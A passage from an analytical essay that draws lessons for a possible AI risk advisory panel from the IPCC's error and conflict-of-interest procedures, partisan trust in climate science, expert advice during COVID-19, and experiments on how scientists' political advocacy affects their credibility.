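3. If the authors agree that it is, staff fix a typographical slip, and the authors write a correction for anything more serious. If they lack the expertise, a review team with at least two outsiders has two months to propose one.
4. If the authors deny the error, they explain why in writing. The co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, and the group has two months to decide who is right.
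5. If the group finds an error and cannot agree on a correction with the authors, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three experts who held no leading role in either that assessment or the current one. They have two months to reach a view.
6. If the two sides still disagree, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum", which describes the alleged error and explains that a later assessment will have to settle it.

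An error in a Summary for Policymakers also has to go to the full panel of governments, which can delegate the decision to the executive committee.

The protocol's best feature is that authors cannot block a complaint by refusing to admit a mistake, but it is slow. Lal rejected the criticism of the glacier date, so the complaint would have followed the longer branch, which takes up to eight months, plus any time spent negotiating. The IPCC tracks open cases on a protected website, so the public wouldn't have known the complaint was under review. The chair also appoints the independent experts and signs the contested erratum, and in January 2010 the chair was a party to the dispute.

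A panel on AI risk could follow the IPCC's procedure for handling possible errors, but on a shorter timeline. It could announce within days that it was examining a claim, and it could let someone other than its chair pick the outside experts.

### Conflicts of interest

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after complaints about Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies. The InterAcademy Council did not investigate those complaints. The current version of the policy (IPCC, 2016) distinguishes a *conflict of interest* from a *bias*. Someone has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A bias is a strongly held view, which the IPCC addresses by choosing authors with different views.

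This distinction would be useful for AI. A researcher with shares in an AI company has a conflict and should sell the shares or stay out of the discussion. A researcher who is convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe has a bias, as does one who finds the idea silly, but a panel could appoint both. The IPCC can also keep an author with an unresolvable conflict if that person's contribution is unique and the IPCC discloses the conflict publicly. An AI panel would probably need this exception often, because many of the leading experts work for AI companies.

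The weak point of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules is secrecy, because a voter who suspects that money influenced a report cannot check. Authors' disclosure forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment ends. Its elected leaders make up most of the committee that rules on difficult cases. According to the IPCC's paper on its rules, members of its bureau were still asking in 2026 for a clearer definition of a conflict and for clarity about who may see the forms.

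### Governments stayed, until one left

Governments never stopped working with the IPCC. They approved two more full sets of reports, one in 2013 and 2014 and the other between 2021 and 2023. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in March 2026 that governments disagreed over the next timetable but all stressed the importance of agreeing on one. Reform may have helped to keep their trust, but it can't have restored it, because they hadn't withdrawn it in 2010.

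The United States has now left the IPCC. It missed a session for the first time in early 2025, according to IISD's *IPCC Agrees Working Group Report Outlines, No Decision on Delivery Timeline*. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international organizations "as soon as possible". The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC among non-UN organizations, although two UN bodies founded it.

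The memorandum's stated reason for leaving all 66 organizations is that staying is contrary to American interests. It doesn't mention glaciers, emails or any other fault in the IPCC's work. The accompanying fact sheet says many of the organizations "promote radical climate policies", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). These are objections to policy, and a better error protocol would not have addressed them.

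It is unclear what leaving the IPCC means in law, because its procedures define members as countries that belong to the World Meteorological Organization or the UN Environment Programme, and neither organization is on Trump's list. In practice, the government stops sending delegates and money. A later president could presumably resume both. American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organizations can also nominate authors.

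### Why American partisans divided

In *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap used ten years of Gallup polls and found that the parties moved steadily apart between 2001 and 2010. Their earlier article, *A Widening Gap* (2008), gives figures for 1997 and 2008. The table shows how many people said that the effects of global warming had already begun.

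| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | Some events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points | The dispute over Santer's chapter (1996) |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points | The Kyoto treaty on cutting emissions |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points | The IPCC shares a Nobel Prize with Al Gore |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points | The emails, the glacier error, a House vote to cap emissions |

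The timing of the scandals suggests that the IPCC's own conduct was not the main cause of the partisan divide. In late 1997, more than a year after the attack on Santer's chapter, the parties still almost agreed. The gap had reached 34 points by March 2008, 20 months before the emails became public.

The other explanation starts with the cost of climate policy. Companies and conservative groups that opposed emissions cuts publicized doubts about the science, and party leaders took sides. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) found that more than 90% of 141 books sceptical of environmental problems had links to conservative think tanks. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned on the issue in late 1997, and found that the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had diverged within months. Robert Brulle and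 colleagues (2012) compared several influences on public concern between 2002 and 2010, and found that cues from political leaders mattered much more than new scientific information. The Nobel Prize was also a party cue, because it linked the IPCC, which had no say in the matter, to the Democrats' 2000 presidential candidate.

But Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that the emails reduced Americans' belief in global warming and trust in scientists, and that the loss of trust was mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. This fits both explanations, because the scientists' conduct gave people a reason for distrust, and the people who responded to it were mostly those already inclined to distrust scientists.

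Between 2008 and 2010, belief in global warming fell by 13 points among Republicans and by 6 among Democrats. Two polls two years apart can't show how much of that was due to the scandals, because other events could also have contributed. A recession had begun, Barack Obama had become president, and in June 2009 the House had passed a bill to cap emissions with only eight Republican votes. The polls also asked about global warming rather than the IPCC, and someone can accept that the climate is warming while thinking badly of the IPCC.

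Britain is a rough comparison, because its voters heard about the same glacier error and the emails came from one of its own universities. Confidence in climate science fell there too, but the main parties had all supported the Climate Change Act of 2008, which only a handful of MPs opposed, and they broadly agreed for years afterwards. That agreement later weakened for reasons that had little to do with the IPCC. In 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal the Act, mainly because of its cost.

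So party cues and organized opposition seem to explain most of the American divide, and the IPCC's conduct a smaller part. That also explains why the reforms did so little for the IPCC's standing with Republicans. They came after the gap had opened, and they addressed complaints about sources and review editors that few voters had made. In 2023, more than ten years after the IPCC finished the reforms, liberals' and conservatives' ratings of climate science still differed by 1.32 points. No poll can show whether the gap would have been smaller if the IPCC had had these rules when Seitz attacked it in 1996.

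## Expert advice during the COVID-19 pandemic

Climate science took about a decade to become a partisan subject in the United States. The parties diverged much faster during the pandemic. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points in the twenty months after April 2020, while Democrats' hardly changed. Critics often blame the experts' conduct. Four episodes illustrate this criticism, and each involved a different fault in how experts gave their advice.

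### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the virus, and that a shortage in hospitals would put health workers and their communities at risk. A reader could fairly ask why a mask would help a nurse if it didn't help the public. Adams didn't explain that a nurse spends all day close to sick patients and knows how to fit a mask.

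At the time, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended masks only for people who were ill and those treating them. On 3 April it extended the advice to people without symptoms. FactCheck.org's *The Science Behind Shifting COVID-19 Face Mask Advice* attributes the change to new evidence that a "significant portion" of infected people spread the virus before or without feeling ill. That is a good reason to think a mask protects other people from its wearer, but it didn't bear on Adams's claim, which was about protecting the wearer.

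It also did not settle how far worry about supplies had shaped the first advice. KFF Health News' *CDC considers shifting guidance on masks*, a press round-up from the end of March, describes officials who feared that new guidance would start a run on hospital-grade masks. It also includes an NBC News headline stating that the science hadn't changed but the guidance might. Adams defended the reversal in July by saying "When we learn better, we do better", according to Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020).

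Officials erred by only half explaining why they had changed their advice. This did no obvious harm at first, since Republican confidence in scientists was still high later that April. But it gave opponents a quotation to use against them. In May an Ohio state legislator, Nino Vitale, recirculated Adams's old remarks with the hashtag #EndMedicalDictatorship, as Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* recounts. Adams could have written in February that nobody yet knew how well masks protected the public, that hospitals were short of them, and that people should therefore leave them for health workers. He could then have changed that advice in April without contradicting himself.

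### The letter supporting protests

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, large protests spread across the country while many places still restricted gatherings. On 30 May, a group of doctors, several with ties to the University of Washington, began circulating an open letter about the protests. By 4 June it had 1,288 signatories, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW doctors, students tackle the other pandemic*. The letter called white supremacy "a lethal public health issue" and said that protests against systemic racism "must be supported".

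Gigafact's *Did public health officials tell Black Lives Matter protesters not to worry* points out that the signatories did not call the protests safe. They recommended masks and distancing "to the extent possible", opposed tear gas, and wanted police to avoid holding arrested people close together. But SouthGATV's *Over 1,000 health professionals sign a letter saying, Don’t shut down protests* quotes them as writing that the way forward was to respond to protesters' demands "in the name of public health". They added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, and singled out protests against stay-at-home orders.

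Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a march might cause, although in June 2020 they had little evidence to work from. Whether the march is worth those infections depends on how much a person values its cause. Someone who had just missed a parent's funeral might well have judged that differently. The signatories were fairly open about their values, so in Pielke's terms this was issue advocacy, and not very stealthy. But they were wrong to present a moral ranking of gatherings as a professional judgment.

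Conservative coverage made the letter sound worse than it was. The Daily Wire's *‘Dozens’ Of Public Health Experts Sign Letter Approving Protests Amid Pandemic* called the signatories "public health officials" and said they had given protesters permission to flout distancing rules, although they had signed as individuals and had asked for distancing. But some actual officials made the confusion easier. *Breaking Trust* (Harrison, 2026), a review of the pandemic's communication failures, notes that New York City told its contact tracers not to ask infected people whether they had attended a protest. The city thereby gave up one way to learn whether the protests were spreading the virus. Harrison also reports that several physicians who had encouraged the summer's demonstrations criticized the January 2021 Capitol riot as a transmission risk.

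Safety advice for any outdoor gathering, whatever its cause, would have given the protesters the same practical help. The doctors could then have supported the cause separately, as citizens.

### The Lancet letter on the virus's origin

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal The Lancet to support their colleagues in China. In *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals*, Calisher, Carroll and colleagues (2020) wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and ended with "We declare no competing interests."

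By then, several teams had analysed the virus's genome and concluded that it came from wildlife. This was evidence against the idea that somebody had designed the virus, but much weaker evidence against an accident, because a laboratory that collects bat viruses could leak one it had never altered. The letter did not distinguish between the two ideas, and a scientist who asked about an accident risked being taken for a conspiracy theorist.

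The letter's organizer, Peter Daszak, ran the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed about $600,000 of American government research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In November 2020 a campaign group published emails that revealed his role in the letter, according to Thacker's BMJ news report *Covid-19*. The Lancet added a disclosure in June 2021, sixteen months after publishing the letter. That month Daszak left a Lancet task force on the pandemic's origins. Its chair, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, shut it down in September over its members' links to Daszak's organization.

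By then some scientists, including Bloom, Chan and colleagues (2021) in *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*, had openly asked for the question to be reopened. Critics said the Lancet letter had stifled early debate, Times Higher Education reported in *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab leak letter*. The conservative press could quote The Lancet's own editor, Richard Horton, who in December 2021 called Daszak's undeclared interest "incendiary" (The Washington Times, 2022).

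The origin is still in dispute. Bannan (2026) reports in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* that the FBI was the only American intelligence agency to favour a laboratory origin in 2021, but the Department of Energy moved to that view in 2023 and the CIA in 2025. Even if the virus came from a market animal, Daszak had a conflict of interest in the IPCC's sense, and readers couldn't allow for it. The other 26 scientists could have published the same letter without him. A statement on the safety of an AI model would have the same weakness if its organizer's laboratory depended on the developer's funding and the signatories didn't disclose this.

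### Two rival statements

On 4 October 2020, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020). They argued that lockdowns were doing severe damage, harming the young and the working class most, and that the risk of death from COVID-19 was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young. They therefore wanted people at low risk to live normally and build up immunity through infection, while "Focused Protection" kept the vulnerable safe. For example, nursing homes would use staff who were already immune, and retired people would have groceries delivered.

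Almost 6,300 scientists and medical practitioners had signed by 7 October, according to The BMJ. One co-signer was Mike Hulme, the climate researcher who had criticized the IPCC's response to its glacier error.

Eighty researchers replied in The Lancet later that month with the John Snow Memorandum. They called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by the scientific evidence" and set out what they saw as the scientific consensus, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a ‘dangerous fallacy’*.

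Both groups accepted that the virus was far deadlier for the old. They disagreed about whether a country could keep it away from old people while it spread among everyone else, and about how long immunity would last. These were factual questions, and in October 2020 there was little evidence on either. The groups also disagreed about how to weigh lost schooling and poorer mental health against deaths from the virus, a question no study could have settled. Both presented their positions on the facts and on this trade-off as what science supported.

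The two groups collected signatures because the United States had no standing body that could make them test each other's claims and publish what remained in dispute. Anyone could sign the Great Barrington Declaration online as a "concerned citizen", and by August 2023 it had about 937,000 names. In an email, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, described it as the work of "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down". When the email became public a year later, it made the lack of such a body look deliberate.

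A party soon adopted the minority view. *Great Barrington Declaration critical review* (2020), a set of slides by opponents, notes that a libertarian think tank paid the declaration's costs and that the Trump administration embraced the idea. In 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job under President Trump.

Giving dissenters a forum can make a small minority look like half the profession. Pimenta, a doctor who signed the memorandum, thought this had already happened and called the divide "manufactured". The IPCC's rule for competing views partly addresses this concern, since it covers only views with significant scientific support. But in a new emergency, it is hard to know how much support a view has until somebody convenes the scientists and asks them.

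### Britain's SAGE

Britain had a central body for expert advice, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its co-chairs, the government's chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and England's chief medical officer Chris Whitty, reported its conclusions to the prime minister. Ministers repeatedly claimed to be "following the science", but in the first months the public couldn't read SAGE's minutes or see who had attended. The government had usually published such papers only after an emergency ended.

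Under pressure, the UK government began regularly publishing SAGE's advice on 29 May 2020. By April 2021 it had released 684 papers and sets of minutes (UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*). The official list of participants omits people who refused permission to be named and officials who attended as observers (UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*). A parliamentary committee with Conservative and Labour members and a Conservative chair still concluded that the initial arrangements "were not open enough" (quoted in Research Professional News' *Parliamentary committee calls for more openness on government bodies*).

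In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, Hallett (2025) found that SAGE's minutes were written as a consensus statement and left out minority opinions. They gave confidence levels only occasionally, ten years after the IPCC had made them routine. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on one of SAGE's modelling groups, told the inquiry that presenting a single view pushed ministers towards a particular course of action.

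Hallett nevertheless judged that the consensus method had worked and had caused a delay of at most two days. She quoted a former deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, who argued that a prime minister faced with a range of opinions would ask the top advisers which one to believe. Policy would then rest on one person's view. She proposed that advisers keep the consensus but also give their level of confidence, the reasons for any uncertainty and a set of options.

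On 20 September 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice, including Gupta, Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. Gupta still signed the declaration two weeks later. The private meeting evidently didn't satisfy her, and it gave the public no chance to compare the arguments.

SAGE's modellers also found that people easily overlook the condition in a conditional estimate. In the autumn of 2020 they drafted worst-case scenarios for what could happen without government countermeasures. The government used these to justify a second lockdown, newspapers treated them as forecasts, and the modellers were blamed when deaths stayed below the scenarios. An AI panel that published a conditional estimate of harm should expect the same, and could at least print the condition inside every chart and headline figure.

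Trust in science fell even though SAGE published its minutes. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the share of people in Britain who trusted science "a lot" dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, although 84% still had at least some trust. This is weak evidence about SAGE because the question was about science in general, and the 2020 figure may have been unusually high, since people rally behind experts early in a crisis. Trust might also have fallen further if the minutes had stayed secret.

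Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish expert advice in future emergencies, with exceptions for matters like national security. The UK Government (2026) replied that it would publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate", because sharing advice could sometimes cause harm. This lets the government decide when to publish advice, even when an early release might embarrass it.

### Why Republicans lost confidence

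Harrison blames the conduct of advisers and leaders for the loss of trust. He lists the pandemic's main events in order, compares them with established rules of risk communication and finds that officials broke nearly all of them. He also reports that trust in doctors and nurses rose while trust in health agencies fell, so people hadn't turned against medicine as a whole. But a timeline can't show what caused the loss of trust. Several of his examples concern politicians, such as mayors and governors who broke their own restrictions, and his account of the virus's origin relies partly on a White House page that argues for a laboratory leak.

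The timing only partly fits this explanation. In the surveys that Kennedy and Kikuchi report, 8 points of the 22-point loss came by November 2020, and the other 14 came between then and December 2021. The mask reversal, the protest letter, the two rival statements and Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden all came before the November survey, so most of the loss came months after most of the famous mistakes. The disclosures about Daszak came in the later period, but so did Biden's inauguration, the vaccines and the fights over vaccine mandates. Commentators also kept retelling the earlier episodes, which could have done damage gradually.

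A second explanation is that Republicans followed their leaders. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) surveyed 3,000 Americans in March 2020 and found that party was the most consistent predictor of their precautions and policy views. The CDC hadn't yet changed its advice on masks, and Republicans still had high confidence in scientists a month later, so the split in behaviour came before the loss of trust.

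Vaccines offer a cleaner comparison. Harrison cites polls in which Republicans became more hesitant after Biden took office, although the vaccines were the same. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned unvaccinated Republicans to see different endorsements of vaccination. Those who saw endorsements from Republican politicians were more inclined to get vaccinated than those who saw endorsements from Democrats. Random assignment rules out the advisers' past conduct and the burden of lockdowns as causes of that difference. But the experiment measured intentions to get vaccinated, not trust in scientists, which may respond differently.

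The third explanation is the hardship the restrictions caused. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from science more than to the science itself. People who had to work in person lost more from closures than people who could work on a laptop, and people without degrees, who are more likely to have in-person jobs, had been moving toward the Republicans. Comparing Republicans in strict and lenient states could help to test this explanation, but governors in those states also differed in what they told people about the experts.

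Two other findings complicate all three accounts. Pearson notes that Americans' confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell between 2020 and 2023. A general loss of faith in institutions would have lowered confidence in scientists whatever they did, but it can't explain why Democrats' confidence in them held up. Hyde cites research in which low trust before the pandemic was a major predictor of a further decline, which suggests that the same mistake loses the most trust among people who were already doubtful.

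This evidence doesn't show how many of the 22 points each of the three explanations accounts for. Within two weeks, a health officer might recommend closing schools, a governor might order it, the president might attack the officer, and a parent might lose a job. A survey question about confidence in "scientists" measures only the combined effect. The timing and the vaccine experiment suggest that party leaders and restrictions mattered more than the four episodes. But the episodes gave hostile politicians true stories to tell, and they were the one of the three causes that scientists could have prevented.

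## Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden and experiments on scientists' advocacy

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Its editors criticized Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, his withdrawal from international agreements and what they called his "disregard for evidence and the truth", according to Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023). Scientific American and The Lancet, neither of which had backed a candidate before, also endorsed Biden.

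Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of one editorial better than polls, which can't separate it from everything else that happened that autumn. Researchers have used such experiments to study how people react when scientists endorse a candidate, back a policy, join a protest or announce that they agree with one another.

### Zhang's experiment

For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults online in late July and early August 2021. Participants first said whether they would choose Biden or Trump if they could vote again. Half then read a short summary of Nature's endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The other half read about the journal's new visual design, in the same format. Both messages described Nature as one of the world's most prestigious journals. Zhang registered the analysis plan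 in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result afterwards. The analysis left out the roughly 9% of participants who wanted neither candidate.

The table shows the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 standard deviations takes someone from the middle to about the bottom fifth. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

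| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05* |
| Requests for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05* |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05* |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02* |
| Belief that Biden would have handled COVID-19 better in 2020 | +0.06* | +0.04* |

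Among people who had not read about the endorsement, Trump supporters trusted Nature's knowledge moderately less than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations. Among those who had read about it, the gap was 1.35 standard deviations. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust very little, so it lowered trust overall as well as widening the partisan gap.

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. As the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered everyone easy articles on how well the vaccines worked against new variants. They could choose articles from Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or none. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about Nature's new design asked for its article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement.

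Trust in American scientists in general fell by much less than trust in Nature, but these scientists had not written the editorial. Semafor reported that Trump supporters also became less likely to seek information on climate change, but Zhang did not measure this. Participants instead read a statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and the endorsement did not significantly affect whether they believed it.

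Before showing people either message, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure of one. This suggests that they lost trust because they learned something new about the journal. If they had just been annoyed by a reminder of politics, their expectations should not have mattered. The result also suggests that organizations with a reputation for neutrality lose the most trust by taking sides.

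Zhang acknowledges that the experiment shows what effect news of the endorsement can have, not how much damage the endorsement did. Each participant answered once, within minutes of reading, so the loss of trust may have faded later. The experiment also had no group that read the same criticism of Trump without an endorsement. Science and the New England Journal of Medicine had criticized Trump that autumn without explicitly endorsing Biden, and it is unclear whether they avoided a similar loss of trust.

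### Nature's defence

Nature published a commentary on the result, *Political endorsements can affect scientific credibility* (2023), which conceded that some readers had lost confidence in the journal and in American scientists. But Nature's editors stood by the endorsement. According to Semafor, they wrote that "inaction has costs, too" and that they would speak up again when the occasion demanded it. Semafor's writer agreed with much of their criticism of Trump but objected that they had no evidence of changing anyone's mind.

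That objection is slightly too strong. Zhang asked about the candidates nine months after the election, when most people had already made up their minds, and left out those who preferred neither. The endorsement was most likely to sway voters who were undecided in October 2020, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. Still, Zhang measured a large loss of trust, and nobody has shown an offsetting benefit. A journal may decide to accept angry readers, but an advisory panel has less freedom to do so because it will need whichever party wins to listen to it.

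### Backing a policy

A panel on AI is unlikely to endorse a presidential candidate, but it may well want to support a bill. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this milder kind of advocacy on 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a Facebook post promoting an interview about his work. The post showed one of six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

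In the mildest version, Wilson discussed recent evidence. In others, he described the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying which, or argued for cutting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants. None of these statements noticeably hurt his credibility, as one of the researchers explained in the Conversation article *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

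The team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the finding but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

Donner's caution seems right, because the experiment covered only fairly gentle advocacy and nothing overtly partisan. Participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, and they never saw the interview, where he would have argued his case. The nuclear exception is also hard to interpret, because one unpopular policy can't show what people disliked about it.

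The experiment also had no version in which Wilson avoided the subject of climate change. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything, and the topic alone may have been enough to lower his credibility with some of them. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) had about 800 Americans read a newspaper piece in which Wilson warned about flu, severe weather, climate change or marijuana without proposing a solution. Controversial topics sometimes changed what people thought of his politics and credibility. Liberals in particular revised their view of his politics when he warned about marijuana, a danger that mostly worries conservatives. So a warning alone can link a scientist to a party if people already associate the danger with that party.

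*Controversy matters* (Beall, Maibach and colleagues, 2017) used the same four topics with 2,453 people and varied the solution the scientist proposed. People found the scientist more credible when he or she suggested an uncontroversial solution, such as an education campaign, than when he or she gave information alone. The advantage disappeared when the scientist called for regulation or mandates. An AI panel may therefore lose little credibility by recommending more testing, but more by recommending a ban.

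Zhang uses a scale proposed by Donner to explain why the endorsement did harm when Kotcher had found only mild effects. On this scale, advocacy is stronger the more it rests on value judgements and the speaker's worldview. Supporting a policy falls somewhere in the middle, and telling people how to vote is close to the top. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in that Kotcher tested an invented individual in 2014, while Zhang tested a famous journal in 2021, after a pandemic had divided the parties over science.

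In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five political topics between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. To test how this affects credibility, they asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles were based on real tweets. Respondents rated politically neutral scientists as the most credible. They rated strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible than neutral ones, strongly Republican scientists 39% less, and moderates of either party 7% to 9% less. Results were similar in a second sample of 2,000 people.

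These averages combine different reactions from Democrats and Republicans. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally favoured scientists who leaned moderately Republican. A left-leaning scientist who posts about politics therefore keeps the trust of Democrats but loses that of Republicans, which widens the partisan gap in trust.

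### Marches, protests and arrests

In April 2017, scientists and their supporters held the March for Science in Washington and many other cities. The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed Americans just before and just after it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, reports that liberals' attitudes toward scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative. This matches the pattern in Zhang's experiment, though the gain among the scientists' allies was clearer in Motta's surveys. But Motta had no comparison group, because everyone in the country could have heard about the march, and other news from the same days could explain some of the change.

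Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, ran an experiment as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, while in others an environmental scientist, Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or joined it.

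Afterwards, participants said how much they trusted environmental scientists in general. The data were 38 times as likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on that trust as if it had one. Republicans trusted environmental scientists far less than Democrats did, but Fraser's involvement did not widen the gap.

The evidence on trust in Fraser himself is weaker. The researchers could only compare a version in which he endorsed the protest with one in which he joined it. No version showed him staying out of politics, so they could not have detected a loss of trust that was the same in both.

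Thürmer and colleagues added that comparison in two experiments. In July 2024, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One went to rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and interviews. People rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 versus 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

A follow-up experiment in September 2025 tested a more extreme form of activism on 636 people. The activist scientist had organized street protests and been arrested for blocking trains, while the other scientist taught and did research. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 and the other scientist's at 8.15. Participants further to the left penalized the activist less. Even people who called themselves activists found the arrested scientist less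 credible, though the difference was less than half as large as among everyone else.

Whether a study finds that activism harms a scientist's credibility can depend on its comparison group. In an earlier experiment by Friedman, students rated the credibility of a scientist with almost the same arrest record at 6.11, and Friedman found no harm. According to Thürmer and colleagues, that study did not include a scientist who stayed out of activism. The activist in their own study scored slightly higher than Friedman's, but almost a point and a half lower than a scientist who was not an activist.

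For a panel, the more important question is whether one member's campaigning also costs the others trust. The experiments give different answers.

| Experiment | What the scientist or journal did | Comparison | Trust in other scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Endorsed a candidate | The same journal changing its design | Fell a little among Trump supporters |
| Kotcher and colleagues | Backed a climate policy | The same scientist describing evidence | No noticeable change |
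| Dablander and colleagues | Endorsed or joined a protest | A protest without a scientist | No change |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Faced arrest at a protest | A scientist who taught and did research | Fell from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7 |

The results in the last two rows seem to conflict, which may be due to the studies' different designs. Thürmer and colleagues showed every participant both kinds of scientist, which invites people to contrast them, and then asked about researchers working on exactly the same topic. Dablander and colleagues showed each participant one article and asked about environmental scientists as a whole. The case of a member of a small AI panel is closer to the first experiment, because the public would associate only a few names with the panel. But neither experiment involved an organization, let alone one with a rule that members speak only for themselves when they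 campaign.

Scientists who protest can reply that trust isn't their only aim. Disruption may attract attention or pressure officials even if people dislike it, as Thürmer and colleagues acknowledge. Friedman's students worried more about climate change after reading about the arrested scientist. But in Dablander and colleagues' experiment, the scientist's involvement did not increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations to environmental groups. In Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment, people felt less inclined to act after reading about the activist.

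Some scientists fear losing their colleagues' trust as well as the public's. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate scientists in Britain and the United States, and some worried mainly about their colleagues, who review their work and judge whether it is sound. Others felt a duty to warn the public. Messling and colleagues also cite evidence that scientists may gain trust when they present policies as options rather than imperatives. That supports Pielke's idea of the honest broker, and it offers scientists who feel this duty a way to discuss policy with less risk to their credibility.

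### What people learn from a consensus

Scientists can also try to persuade people without advocating anything by announcing how many of them agree. The best-known example is the 97% agreement figure for climate scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) argue that such a number gives people information about the scientists as well as the climate. Near-unanimity could mean that skilled people have all found the truth, or that they would say the same thing whatever the evidence.

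They define *bias* as the chance that a scientist states a position regardless of the evidence, and *skill* as the chance that an unbiased scientist identifies the truth. The same announcement can affect two people differently. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a panel reports that 97 of 100 experts agree that a certain AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ann and Ben both start out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. Ann sees a 10% chance that the whole field is biased toward alarm, and Ben sees a 60% chance.

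Both assume that honest experts would agree this closely 80% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and that a biased field would always agree. The table shows how many of 1,000 imaginary cases end in near-unanimous agreement for each of them.

| Situation | Ann: cases, and those with agreement | Ben: cases, and those with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest experts, claim true | 450, of which 360 | 200, of which 160 |
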